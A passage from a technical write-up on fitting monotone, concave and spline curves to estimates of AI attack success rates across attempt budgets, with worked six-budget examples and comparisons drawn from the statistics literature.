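The estimate at budget 4 is 0.13, while isotonic regression gives 0.1. It uses all 25 runs that were allowed at least two attempts, whereas the isotonic value uses ten. The estimate has much less data behind it at the largest budgets, where one success with only two runs left raises it from 0.45 to 0.72.

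The extra information is valid only if the cap does not affect how a run begins. If it does, the early part of a long run is not reliable evidence about short budgets, and the evaluator should go back to isotonic regression on the yes-or-no results.

Dropping the runs that hit their cap would make attack success look far more common than it is. Kaplan and Meier illustrate the same mistake with an example of 1,100 items on test. They estimate that 12.7% survive for two years, but leaving out the 250 items whose test ended after one year would lower the estimate to 1.8%.

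If all runs have the same cap and none stops early, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at any budget up to the cap is the share of runs that have succeeded by that budget. McFadyen and colleagues plotted this share for tasks scored as success or failure. An analyst could instead treat the unsuccessful runs that their second model stopped before the cap as runs whose observation ended early, which would raise the curve.

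This would not be an improvement if the method's main assumption fails. The method assumes that when observation ends is unrelated to when success would have come. Kaplan and Meier warn that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". A run that stops because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer is probably less likely to succeed than one still trying new answers.

### Concave regression as a quadratic programme

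Concave regression minimises the same sum of squares under stricter conditions on the gain per attempt. For budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, these are

(θ₂ − θ₁)/1 ≥ (θ₃ − θ₂)/2 ≥ (θ₄ − θ₃)/4 ≥ (θ₅ − θ₄)/8 ≥ (θ₆ − θ₅)/16 ≥ 0

The divisors are the distances between budgets, so this method, unlike isotonic regression, depends on how the budgets are spaced along the horizontal axis. A quadratic objective with linear constraints is called a quadratic programme, and standard software solves one of this size instantly. Clifford Hildreth used the idea in the 1950s for production functions in economics, where each extra unit of input adds no more output than the last. Guntuboyina and Sen date his work to around the same time as Brunk's on monotone curves. Concave regression has no explicit formula like the one for isotonic regression, but we can check a proposed answer by hand.

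For the six-budget example, the fitted values are 0, 0.10, 0.14, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.73. The first equals the raw rate, and the other five lie on the ordinary least-squares line fitted to the last five raw rates. Those five points have a mean budget of 12.4 and a mean rate of 0.32, and the line's slope is 12.56/595.2, or about 0.021 per attempt. The curve rises faster over the first interval, by 0.10 per attempt, so it satisfies all the constraints.

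We still need to check that no other permitted curve fits better than the straight line. Permitted curves differ from straight lines only in that they can bend downwards at budget 4, 8 or 16. To test a bend at budget b, we multiply each residual (raw rate minus fitted rate) beyond b by its distance from b and add the results. If the sum is positive, a downward bend makes the fit worse. The sums are 0.20 at budget 4, 0.03 at budget 8 and 1.06 at budget 16, so the line should stay straight. Because the problem is convex, a fit that no small permitted change can improve is the best one overall.

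This fit gives no gain from the first attempt and ten points from the second, although under the attempt model the second gain can never exceed the first. The constraints allow this because they begin at budget 1. Evaluators who use concave regression on attempts should always include a success rate of zero at zero attempts, a point we know without any data. Adding it here changes the fit to 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.73.

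Least squares and maximum likelihood no longer agree exactly, because the fitted values along a sloping line are not simple averages. Without the added point, maximum likelihood gives 0, 0.11, 0.16, 0.24, 0.41 and 0.74, which differ from the least squares values by at most 0.02. *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) cites work by Dümbgen, Freitag-Wolf and Jongbloed on maximum likelihood for current status data when the curve is concave, or convex and then concave.

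### S-shaped fits for other axes

The result is very different if the concavity constraint is applied to log attempts. The best fit to the six-budget example is then a straight line in log attempts. It rises from −0.05 at budget 1, which is impossible for a success rate, to 0.58 at budget 32, which is 22 percentage points below the raw rate.

If the axis has to be something other than attempts, a less restrictive shape than a concave curve may be safer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric, tuning-free estimation of S-shaped functions*, fit curves that rise throughout, steepening up to some point and flattening after it. To choose that point from the data, one can fit the best curve for each possible position and keep the one with the smallest squared error. Concave curves are the special case where the point is at the left end. An S-shape suits a token budget on a single task,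 where the curve can start flat.

With few budgets, however, the method may be unable to tell steepening from flattening. Feng and colleagues give an example with values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 at four equally spaced points. Two curves fit these values equally well, one rising fastest at the start and the other at the end. On the six-budget example in log attempts, the fit is 0.05, 0.10, 0.14, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.80, which never flattens. The true curve must flatten eventually because no rate can exceed 100%, but these data do not show where.

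A success curve also doesn't have to be S-shaped in log attempts. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half p = 0.001. Going from 2 to 4 attempts adds 9.5 percentage points, going from 8 to 16 adds only 0.6, and going from 256 to 512 adds 8.7. The curve flattens once the attack has succeeded on nearly all the easy tasks, then steepens again as it starts to succeed on the hard ones. Plotted against the number of attempts instead of its log, the same curve is concave, so concave regression on that axis is the better choice when the evaluator can count attempts.

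### Centred isotonic regression and flat steps

Isotonic fits have flat steps wherever the algorithm has pooled budgets, while most true curves keep rising. These steps make it hard to tell how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In the six-budget example, the fit is 30% at both 8 and 16 attempts, so any budget in that range is an equally good estimate of the attempts needed to reach 30%.

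*Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) offers a remedy developed for studies of drug doses. When two neighbours are out of order, the method averages their positions as well as their rates and replaces the pair with a single point. It then connects the remaining points with straight lines. In the example, budgets 2 and 4 become one point at 3 attempts with a rate of 0.1, and budgets 8 and 16 become one at 12 attempts with a rate of 0.3. The answer to the attacker's question is now 12 attempts. The method also pools equal neighbours, unless they are all 0 or all 1, and it keeps a flat stretch where pooling involves the smallest or largest budget.

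Averaging the positions brings the horizontal axis back in. In log attempts, the two pooled points lie at about 2.8 and 11.3 attempts, and the curve between them changes too:

| Budget (attempts) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Centred, in attempts | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Centred, in log attempts | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
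| Concave, in attempts, from zero | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

At budget 16, the centred estimate changes by seven points depending on the choice of axis. The centred fit in attempts is close to the concave fit at most budgets, although it does not require concavity.

Oron and Flournoy tested the method on thousands of simulated curves, with five doses and 20, 40 or 80 observations in total. The smallest samples had four observations per dose, slightly fewer than five runs per budget. For two common families of smooth curves, the centred and ordinary fits differed in a little under half of the simulations with 20 observations. Where they differed, centring roughly halved the mean squared error.

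On staircase-shaped curves, centring instead raised the mean squared error by about a third with 20 observations and more than doubled it with 80, because it replaced real steps with slopes. Oron and Flournoy regard such curves as rare in dose studies. The curves may be more common in attack data plotted on a logarithmic axis, since a mixture of easy and very hard tasks produces that shape. An evaluator who expects such a mixture should use the ordinary isotonic fit, or centre on the number of attempts rather than its logarithm.

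## How much error does the monotone constraint remove?

With separate-budget data, isotonic regression moves the estimates closer to the true curve if that curve rises. The improvement is large when the true rate barely changes from budget to budget and small when each rise is large compared with the noise. The estimate at the largest budget, which usually matters most, improves less than those at the middle budgets.

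### Why the fit is never further from a rising truth

The true curve lies in the same convex cone as the fit. Together with the raw rates, they make a triangle whose angle at the fit is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, we could move a short way from the fit towards the truth, stay inside the cone (a mixture of two rising curves also rises) and get closer to the raw rates, so the fit would not have been the nearest point. Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, uses the resulting inequality:

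(fit to truth)² ≤ (raw rates to truth)² − (raw rates to fit)²

Each term is a sum of squared differences over all the budgets. The inequality holds for every data set, not just on average. In the six-budget example, pooling moved four rates by 0.1 each, so it lowered the total squared error by at least 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 for any true curve that never decreases with budget. The same argument applies to concave regression if the true curve is concave. The concave fit from zero lies further from the raw rates, so its guaranteed reduction is larger, at about 0.105.

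The guarantee applies to the total error across budgets, so pooling can still increase the error at a single budget. If the true rate at budget 2 was 0.2, the raw rate there was exactly right, and pooling made the estimate worse.

### From flat curves to steep ones

Suppose there are m budgets, and the raw rates have independent errors with the same variance σ². Their total expected squared error is mσ². If the true curve is flat, isotonic regression reduces this to

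σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The case of two budgets shows where the fractions come from. The error in the average of the two rates contributes σ² to the total, and pooling does not change it. The error in their difference contributes another σ². If the true rate is the same at both budgets, the estimated difference has the wrong sign half the time. Pooling then sets it to zero, so on average only σ²/2 of the error from the difference remains.

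For six budgets the total squared error is 2.45σ² instead of 6σ², and for 100 budgets it is 5.2σ² instead of 100σ². Guntuboyina and Sen give the formula for normal errors, but it also holds for binomial counts if every budget has the same true rate and the same number of runs. With a true rate of 30% and five runs at each of six budgets, the typical error falls from about 20 percentage points to 13. Reaching 13 points without the constraint would take about 12 runs per budget.

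The saving shrinks as the true curve gets steeper, because chance reversals become rarer. For two budgets with normal errors, the totals are:

| True rise between the two budgets | 0 | σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2σ² | 2σ² | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| Isotonic regression | 1.50σ² | 1.66σ² | 1.87σ² | 1.97σ² |

With five runs, σ is about 0.2 for rates near the middle of the range. The constraint therefore removes very little error when the true rise is 40 points.

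Bellec's results also cover curves between these extremes. If the true curve has several flat levels, the expected error is at most the sum of the flat-curve formula applied to each level. For six budgets, this bound is 3.67σ² with two levels of three budgets, 4.5σ² with three levels of two, and the full 6σ² with six different levels. A gently rising curve can be treated as flat if the squared gap between the two curves is added to the bound. If the true rate climbs in equal steps from 20% to 40% and σ² is 0.042, the gap adds 0.028 and the expected error is at most about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the raw rates.

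Where does the six-budget example lie? Meyer and Woodroofe (2000), in *On the Degrees of Freedom in Shape-Restricted Regression*, treat the number of distinct fitted values, D, as the number of parameters that the fit has used. They prove that the expected error is at most σ² times the average of D, and they give an unbiased estimate of the error for normal data:

estimated total error = (raw rates to fit)² + 2σ²D − mσ²

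The example has four distinct fitted values (0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8), so D = 4. We can estimate σ² with p̂(1 − p̂)/(r − 1), an unbiased estimate of the variance of a rate p̂ from r runs, which averages 0.03 over the six budgets. The estimated error is then 0.04 + 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.10, or 3.3σ², compared with 0.18 for the raw rates. This is closer to the flat case than to the steep one.

This figure is rough because five-run rates are not normally distributed and their variances differ between budgets. The estimate is also very noisy when computed from a single data set, and could be negative with other data.

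### What a smooth curve would save

A spline with K free parameters, fitted by least squares, has a total expected error of Kσ² plus squared bias. The bias is the gap between the truth and the closest curve the spline can produce. Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen (2015), in *On Risk Bounds in Isotonic and Other Shape Restricted Regression Problems*, point out that K plays the same role as D in isotonic regression, but the analyst fixes K in advance, while D depends on the data.

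The simplest case is a single quadratic in log attempts, with three parameters and no interior knots. If the true rate is 30% at every budget, the quadratic's total error with five runs per budget is 0.126, compared with 0.103 for isotonic regression.

The quadratic does better on a smoothly rising curve. An attack that works 5% of the time on each independent attempt has true success rates of 5%, 10%, 19%, 34%, 56% and 81% at the six budgets. A quadratic can fit these almost perfectly, and its total error is 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the raw rates. Isotonic regression removes less error here because the last few rises are about as large as the noise.

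The quadratic fits badly if the success rate jumps at some budget, for instance because an agent needs that much to finish. Suppose the true rate is 0 at the three smaller budgets and 80% at the three larger ones. Isotonic regression lowers the total error from 0.096 to 0.059, but the quadratic raises it to 0.27, and nearly all of that is bias. Its average estimate at budget 4 is about 30%, where the true rate is 0. More knots would reduce this bias, but they would increase K and make the result depend on where the analyst put them.

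### Why the published rates say little about six budgets

Theorists usually describe these methods by how fast the mean squared error per budget shrinks as the number of budgets, n, grows, with one noisy success rate measured at each budget. For monotone curves in general, the error shrinks like n^(−2/3), so doubling the number of budgets cuts it by about 37%. Guntuboyina and Sen (2013), in *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression*, prove a rate of n^(−4/5) for convex curves, apart from logarithmic factors, so each doubling cuts the error by about 43%. The same rate applies to concave curves.

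Both methods have lower error when the true curve is simple, even if the analyst does not know that it is. The error shrinks nearly like 1/n if the curve has only a few flat pieces (for isotonic regression) or a few straight ones (for concave regression). Chatterjee and colleagues show that the error of isotonic regression shrinks at rates ranging from (log n)/n for a flat curve to n^(−2/3) for a steadily rising one.

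These results leave out the constants, which matter a lot when n is six. *Risk Bounds in Isotonic Regression* (Zhang, 2002) proves a bound that holds for any number of budgets, and Bellec gives an upper limit of 12.3 for its constant. With that constant, six budgets, σ² = 0.03 and a true rise of 80 points, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.48 per budget. This is 16 times the error of the raw rates, so the bound is too loose to be useful here.

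An evaluator who can afford more tests will usually add runs at the same six sampling budgets, which is not how the theory adds data. Extra runs reduce σ² by the same proportion for every method, and the error shrinks like one over the number of runs. As σ falls below the true rises in success rate between budgets, isotonic regression changes the raw rates less often and its advantage disappears, so the constraint helps most when there are few runs.

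For concave regression, the spacing of the budgets also matters. The n^(−4/5) rate assumes roughly even spacing. Bellec proves that with some geometrically spaced points, no method can do better than n^(−2/3), the rate for monotone curves. Evaluators use geometric spacing when they double the budget each time, and concavity in attempts then requires only that each rise in attack success be at most twice the previous one. If they multiply the budget by ten each time, a rise can be ten times the previous one, and the constraint will seldom rule out anything that monotonicity allows.

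### How far one run can move the fit

Isotonic regression limits how much one odd run can change the fit, which a small average error alone would not guarantee. Yang and Barber (2017), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, prove that if the raw rates change by at most d at every budget, the fitted rates also change by at most d at every budget. This is because each fitted value is a minimum of maximums of averages of the raw rates. If no raw rate rises by more than d, no average of them does, and neither does any maximum or minimum of those averages. The same holds for falls.

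One flipped run out of five changes one raw rate by 0.2, so no fitted value can change by more than 0.2. Yang and Barber's theorem also covers the sum of the absolute changes, which cannot exceed the sum in the raw data. With equal numbers of runs, a single flip changes the fitted values by exactly 0.2 in total, because pooling preserves the overall number of successes and all the changes go in the same direction. In the six-budget example:

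| Flipped run | Change in the fitted rates |
|---|---|
| Budget 1, failure to success | +0.13 at budget 1, +0.03 at budgets 2 and 4 |
| Budget 8, success to failure | −0.10 at budgets 8 and 16 |
| Budget 32, success to failure | −0.20 at budget 32 |

Where several budgets are pooled, the fit averages the effect of a flipped run across them. Budget 32 isn't pooled with any other, so a flipped run there changes the fitted rate as much as it changes the raw rate.

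Yang and Barber leave open whether their result extends to convex and concave regression. The bound on the largest change does not extend, because in the concave fit from zero, small changes of size d in the raw rates, some up and some down, can move the fitted value at budget 32 by about 1.3d. The two methods respond similarly to a single flipped run. Turning one success at budget 32 into a failure lowers the concave estimate there from 0.73 to 0.55 and raises the estimate at budget 8 by nearly three percentage points.

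### The largest budget gains least

The fitted value at the largest budget is the highest of the last raw rate, the average of the last two rates, the average of the last three, and so on, so it can never be below the last raw rate. If that rate is too low by chance, pooling may raise it, but pooling cannot lower it if it is too high. At the smallest budget, pooling can lower the rate but cannot raise it.

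If the true success rate is the same at all six budgets and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the monotone fit overestimates the rate at the largest budget by about 0.49σ on average. For a true rate of 30% and five runs per budget, that is about ten percentage points. Pooling still reduces the typical error at the largest budget, but only from about 20 points to 17, compared with about 11 at the four middle budgets.

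Babii and Kumar (2019), in *Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that this bias need not disappear in large samples. In their data, each observation has its own position on the horizontal axis, so a larger sample adds observations near the end but never more at the end itself. An evaluator who adds runs at the same budgets does not have this problem, because the raw rate at the largest budget becomes accurate. Dai, Song and colleagues (2019), in *The bias of isotonic regression*, prove that the bias in the middle of the range shrinks like n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, for smooth, strictly rising curves. Their result does not help with only six budgets, because it excludes a zone at each end, and the two zones would cover all six budgets even if the unknown constant in their width were only 1.

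The available corrections don't suit this problem well. Babii and Kumar read the fitted curve slightly inside the range, for instance at a distance of n^(−1/3) from the end when the range has length 1. With 30 runs this is about a third of the range, so an analyst would be using the estimate for 22 attempts as the estimate for 32. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) describes another correction, for a related method that penalises falls instead of forbidding them. This correction adds a fixed amount to the first rate and subtracts the same amount from the last before fitting. The analyst has to choose that amount, and one of the main attractions of isotonic regression is that it has no tuning parameter to choose.

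When errors are independent and normal, the constrained estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the raw rate at every budget, including the largest. Lee (1981) proved this in *The Quadratic Loss of Isotonic Regression Under Normality*. Kelly (1989), in *Stochastic Reduction of Loss in Estimating Normal Means by Isotonic Regression*, proved the stronger result that, for any given margin, the constrained estimate is no more likely than the raw rate to miss the true rate by more than that margin.

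The result can fail for counts of rare successes. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% at all six budgets, with five runs at each. Usually every run fails, but occasionally one succeeds. The raw rate at budget 32 is badly wrong only if that success happens at budget 32. The isotonic estimate there is also badly wrong if the success happens at a smaller budget, because pooling spreads it to larger budgets. One success at budget 16 gives an estimate of 10% at both 16 and 32, and one at budget 1 gives 3% at every budget. The isotonic estimate's mean squared error at budget 32 is then about 1.5 times that of the raw rate, although its total over all budgets is still 59% lower.

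Rates this low are realistic, since Anthropic reported a one-attempt rate of 0.1% for Fable 5.1. An evaluator who mainly wants the success rate of a rare attack at the largest budget should report the raw rate there. The monotone fit's upward bias at least errs on the side of caution when the question is how dangerous an attack could be, but it makes a model look better than it is when a developer is reporting the model's capability.

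### A bad batch

Everything so far assumes that the errors are random. If something goes wrong with all five runs at one budget, isotonic regression treats the result as ordinary data. For example, if a server failure makes every run at budget 32 fail, the raw rate there is 0 instead of 0.8, and the fit becomes 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The fitted curve looks like an attack that levels off at 20%, with no sign of the server failure.

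A fault at a middle budget also changes the estimates at lower and higher budgets. If a broken judge marks all five runs at budget 4 as successes, the fit changes to 0, 0.2, 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.8. Four of the six estimates rise, two by 23 points and one by 43. This much movement is consistent with the contraction result because the raw rate at budget 4 changed by 100 points.

A median resists extreme values better than a mean, and isotonic regression has a median version. *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2019) treats isotonic fits for means, quantiles and other summaries in one framework. With the broken judge, applying the median version to the six rates lowers the estimate at budgets 4, 8 and 16 from 0.53 to 0.4, a modest improvement. Applying it to the individual runs would be of little use, since the median of a set of successes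 and failures is normally 0 or 1. The median version does not correct the server failure, where the estimate at budget 32 is still 0.2. No choice of average can reveal that this batch was bad, because it is the only one at the largest budget and there is no larger budget to compare it with.

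## Are spline fits less stable, and does a monotone constraint cure them?

A single-knot spline fit to the six-budget example depends heavily on where the analyst puts the knot. Requiring the curve to rise doesn't help, because the fits already rise. The constraint does more with many knots, since it then limits how closely the curve can follow the noise.

### Building a spline and choosing its knots

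The simplest spline is a straight line that can change slope at one point. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of the budget, so that one unit of x is one doubling. A linear spline with a knot at q is

f(x) = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − q)

The slope is b before the knot and b + c after it. Once the analyst fixes q, ordinary least squares finds a, b and c, and each extra knot adds another term of the same kind. *Genetic Algorithms in Regression* (2026) defines a spline of degree d as polynomials of degree d joined so that the curve and its first d − 1 derivatives are continuous at every knot. It has d + 1 parameters plus one for each knot, so a cubic spline with two knots has six parameters, the same as the number of budgets in the example.

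Analysts often place the knots by a simple rule, such as equal spacing or equal shares of the data between knots. They can also search for suitable knots. *Automatic knot selection in smooth additive models* (2026) describes methods that add and remove knots one at a time from a list of candidates, and others that let a knot move anywhere. A third option is to use more knots than the data could otherwise support and penalize roughness. The analyst or an automatic rule must then choose the size of the penalty.

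### One knot in the six-budget example

These are the least-squares fits with one knot at 4, 8 or 16 attempts. The values in the column for 64 attempts come from extending the last straight piece by one doubling.

| Knot | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Squared misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.146 |
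| 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.076 |

Moving the knot changes the estimated success rate at 16 attempts by 19 percentage points. If each raw rate has a standard error of 20 points, that estimate has a standard error of 11 points with the knot at 4 or 8 and 15 points with the knot at 16. The choice of knot can therefore change the estimate by more than its standard error. At 64 attempts, the fits range from 87% to an impossible 132%.

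None of these curves ever falls (the first is flat up to 4 attempts and then rises), so a monotone constraint would leave all three unchanged.

The knot at 16 also makes the fit very sensitive to single runs. Only one budget lies beyond that knot, so the last piece passes exactly through the raw rate at 32. If one of the four successes there had been a failure, the fitted value at 32 would drop from 0.80 to 0.60, and the value at 64 would drop twice as far, from 1.32 to 0.92. The same change would move the value at 64 by 0.20 with the knot at 4 and by 0.26 with the knot at 8.

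### Searching for the knot makes this worse

Choosing the knot that fits best would select 16 here, because its squared error is little more than half that of the others. But that knot also gives the least stable fit and the impossible forecast.

*Genetic Algorithms in Regression* restricts knots to positions that have data. Without that restriction, the search has no single answer in our example. Any knot from 16 up to just below 32 gives the same misfit of 0.076, because the first piece always fits the first five rates and the last piece passes through the sixth. But the last piece gets steeper as the knot moves later. A knot at 24 attempts gives a fitted value of 1.97 at 64 attempts, and this value grows without limit as the knot approaches 32.

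We cannot settle this with cross-validation either, which scores a model on data left out of the fit. If we leave out budget 32, no data remain to determine the slope beyond 16.

Researchers who predict a model's loss (its average prediction error) from the resources used to train it have a similar problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed data on which two power-law curves came within 1% of the best possible fitting loss. At 300 times the largest training run in the data, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power they implied for reaching the same loss. Power laws have no knots, so the problem is not limited to splines, and a good fit within the range of the data can leave the curve almost undetermined outside it.

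### Many knots and a penalty

With a knot at every budget, a linear spline can pass through all six raw rates. A roughness penalty stops it from doing so. One common version minimises

Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ)² + λ Σ(θᵢ₋₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)²

where the y's are the raw rates and the θs the fitted ones. The second sum is zero for a straight line and grows with every bend. A small λ gives nearly the raw rates, and a very large one gives nearly a straight line.

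| λ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The estimates no longer depend on the knots, but changing the penalty weight λ moves the estimate at 16 attempts by 14 points and the estimate at 64 attempts by 45 points. With the lightest penalty, the curve also falls between 2 and 4 attempts, so a monotone constraint would change that fit.

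### Ramsay's I-splines

The usual way to keep a spline from falling comes from *Monotone Regression Splines in Action* (Ramsay, 1988), whose applications included dose-response curves and the analysis of test questions. The method uses overlapping bumps called M-splines. Each is never negative, has an area of one, and is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals between knots. Integrating an M-spline gives an I-spline, a smooth step that climbs from 0 to 1 across the bump and then stays at 1. The fitted curve is a constant plus a weighted sum of these steps. If no weight is negative, the curve cannot fall anywhere, including between the tested budgets.

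For flat-topped bumps, the steps are straight ramps and the result is a linear spline. The earlier fit with a knot at 8 attempts is

f = 0.02 + 0.19·I₁ + 0.46·I₂

where I₁ climbs from 0 to 1 between 1 and 8 attempts and I₂ does so between 8 and 32. Both weights came out positive without any constraint, which is why the constraint has no effect.

Software often uses another set of building blocks, called B-splines. *I-SplineFlow* (2026), a paper on generative models, proves that an I-spline curve is the same as a B-spline curve whose coefficients never decrease. Each B-spline coefficient is the sum of the I-spline weights up to that point. Comparing "monotone B-splines" with I-splines of the same degree and knots therefore compares two forms of the same model.

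Meyer (2008), in *Inference using shape-restricted regression splines*, points out that non-negative weights allow every rising spline when the pieces are linear or quadratic, but exclude some rising cubic splines, which are smoother. Meyer instead requires only that the cubic curve rise from one data point to the next, then redraws it between the points if it dips there.

### Meyer's case for shape constraints

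In the same paper, Meyer makes the strongest claim for constrained splines. Meyer agrees that ordinary regression splines are sensitive to the number and placement of knots, but argues that they become "robust to knot choices" when the analyst can assume the curve's shape. A monotone curve cannot have peaks and valleys, and a convex or concave one cannot wiggle at all, so extra knots are less likely to distort the fit.

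Meyer's examples support this. In data on the ages and incomes of 205 Canadian workers, an unconstrained spline with an automatically chosen penalty dips at about age 41, whereas concave splines with three, five and seven knots are almost indistinguishable. Meyer also fitted parallel falling, convex curves to onion yields against planting density at two locations. The estimated gap between the curves was 0.335 on a log scale with two, three or four knots and 0.338 with five or six.

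Meyer also ran simulations, with 10,000 data sets for each setting. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the true curve was either a straight line rising by 4 or a steep S rising by about 5. These are the typical errors:

| True curve | Data points | Isotonic | Monotone spline, 2 knots | Monotone spline, 4 knots | Penalised spline, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
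| Line | 200 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Steep S | 40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Steep S | 200 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The number of knots matters a great deal on the steep S but hardly at all on the straight line. With 200 points on the S, the two-knot spline's error is about 60% larger than the four-knot spline's and barely smaller than isotonic regression's. Meyer explains that two knots do not let the curve climb fast enough and that a function with rapid rises may need more.

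The simulations resemble attack data in how far the curves rise relative to the noise. Five-run success rates have a standard error of about 0.2, so a curve that climbs by 80 percentage points rises by about four standard errors, about as much as Meyer's curves do. But the smallest data sets in this comparison have 40 points along the axis, and the six-budget example has six. Meyer cites a theoretical guide for the number of knots. Applied to quadratic pieces, it gives two or three knots for up to about 500 points. For six points it gives about one, and a knot's position matters most when there is only one.

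Meyer also proves that when the true curve has the assumed shape, the constrained spline is never further from it than the unconstrained spline with the same knots. The proof uses the triangle argument for isotonic regression, but here it needs a condition that the proposition does not state: the spline closest to the truth must itself have the assumed shape. If the true success rate is 0 at the first five budgets and 80% at 32, the closest linear spline with a knot at 4 dips before it climbs. Without noise, the unconstrained fit then has a total squared error of 0.196 and the monotone fit 0.213. A constraint cannot correct a badly placed knot, though the difference here is small and a better-placed knot removes it.

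### What happens as knots are added

The one-knot results are compatible with Meyer's claim, which concerns fits with many knots. With few knots, the curve is too stiff to follow the noise, and most of the error comes from where the knots are placed. With many knots, their placement no longer matters and the main risk is overfitting. The monotone constraint addresses only the overfitting. The next table shows the constraint starting to take effect in the six-budget example.

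| Knots | Monotone? | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16 | no | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 8, 16 | yes | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | no | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | yes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

With two knots, the unconstrained curve falls between 8 and 16 attempts. In I-spline terms, the middle step has a weight of −0.10. The constrained fit sets that weight to zero and refits the others.

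With a knot at each of the four inner budgets, the unconstrained spline reproduces the raw rates and the monotone one reproduces the isotonic fit. Adding more knots between the budgets does not change the fitted rates in the table. A monotone linear spline therefore cannot overfit more than isotonic regression, however many knots it has.

Fits within that limit can still be quite noisy. In Meyer's simulations with a straight line and 40 points, the error rises from 0.31 with two knots to 0.34 with four and 0.43 for isotonic regression. The limit gives no protection beyond the last budget. The final piece of the monotone fit climbs by 50 percentage points per doubling because it joins a pooled rate of 0.3 to a raw rate of 0.8. Extended to 64 attempts, it reaches 130%.

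### Concavity does more

Meyer expected the greatest benefit where the analyst can also assume convexity or concavity, and the simulations support this. When the true curve was 4x² and there were 40 points, rising convex splines with two and four knots both had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the unconstrained penalised spline. Even without smoothing, rising convex regression had an error of 0.31.

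The six-budget example shows the same effect if we fit a one-knot spline in attempts, start it at zero success for zero attempts, and require it to be concave. With the knot at 4, 8 or 16, the fitted success rate at 16 attempts is 0.39, 0.40 or 0.38. Without the concavity requirement, the last of these would be 0.32. So the constraint cuts the spread from eight points to two. (Part of the improvement over the earlier fits comes from the change of axis and the fixed starting point, since even the unconstrained values differ by less than 19 points.)

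An evaluator who has good reason to believe that attempts are independent can therefore use a concave spline without worrying much about the knots, at least within the tested range. At 64 attempts, which is outside that range, the three concave fits give impossible success rates of 146%, 139% and 152%, although they agree fairly well with one another.

### A monotone spline with 20 measurements

Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, tested how much of a monotone spline's accuracy comes from the constraint. They work in chemistry, where many responses start at zero and rise to a plateau, such as the amount of gas that sticks to a surface as exposure increases. Their model uses 25 I-splines with knots evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. A penalty on bends in the logarithms of the splines' weights keeps neighbouring weights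 similar. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible curves.

They simulated five kinds of saturation curve, each with 50 sets of random noise. Every model started from five measurements and then chose 15 more, each time measuring where it was least certain. They compared the spline with versions that had no penalty and with Gaussian processes, which are smooth-curve models with no monotone constraint. The errors are fractions of the plateau:

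| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Monotone spline, 25 steps, penalty | 0.039 |
| Gaussian process, log axis, fixed at zero | 0.049 |
| Gaussian process, log axis | 0.053 |
| Monotone spline, 11 steps, no penalty | 0.059 |
| Monotone spline, 25 steps, no penalty | 0.078 |
| Gaussian process, ordinary axis | 0.095 |

Without a penalty, the monotone spline did worse than an unconstrained model with the same axis and starting point, and it got worse with more steps. Navabi and Takoudis conclude that the accuracy comes from the logarithmic axis and the penalty, with almost none from the monotone constraint. The unpenalised splines did relatively worse as the noise increased, though they had expected the constraint to help more.

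This result fits the pattern in Meyer's table, where adding knots to an already adequate monotone spline also increased the error. The effect is more severe here, though, partly because the unpenalised version gave every weight an independent prior, so it was not the least-squares fit that becomes isotonic regression with enough knots.

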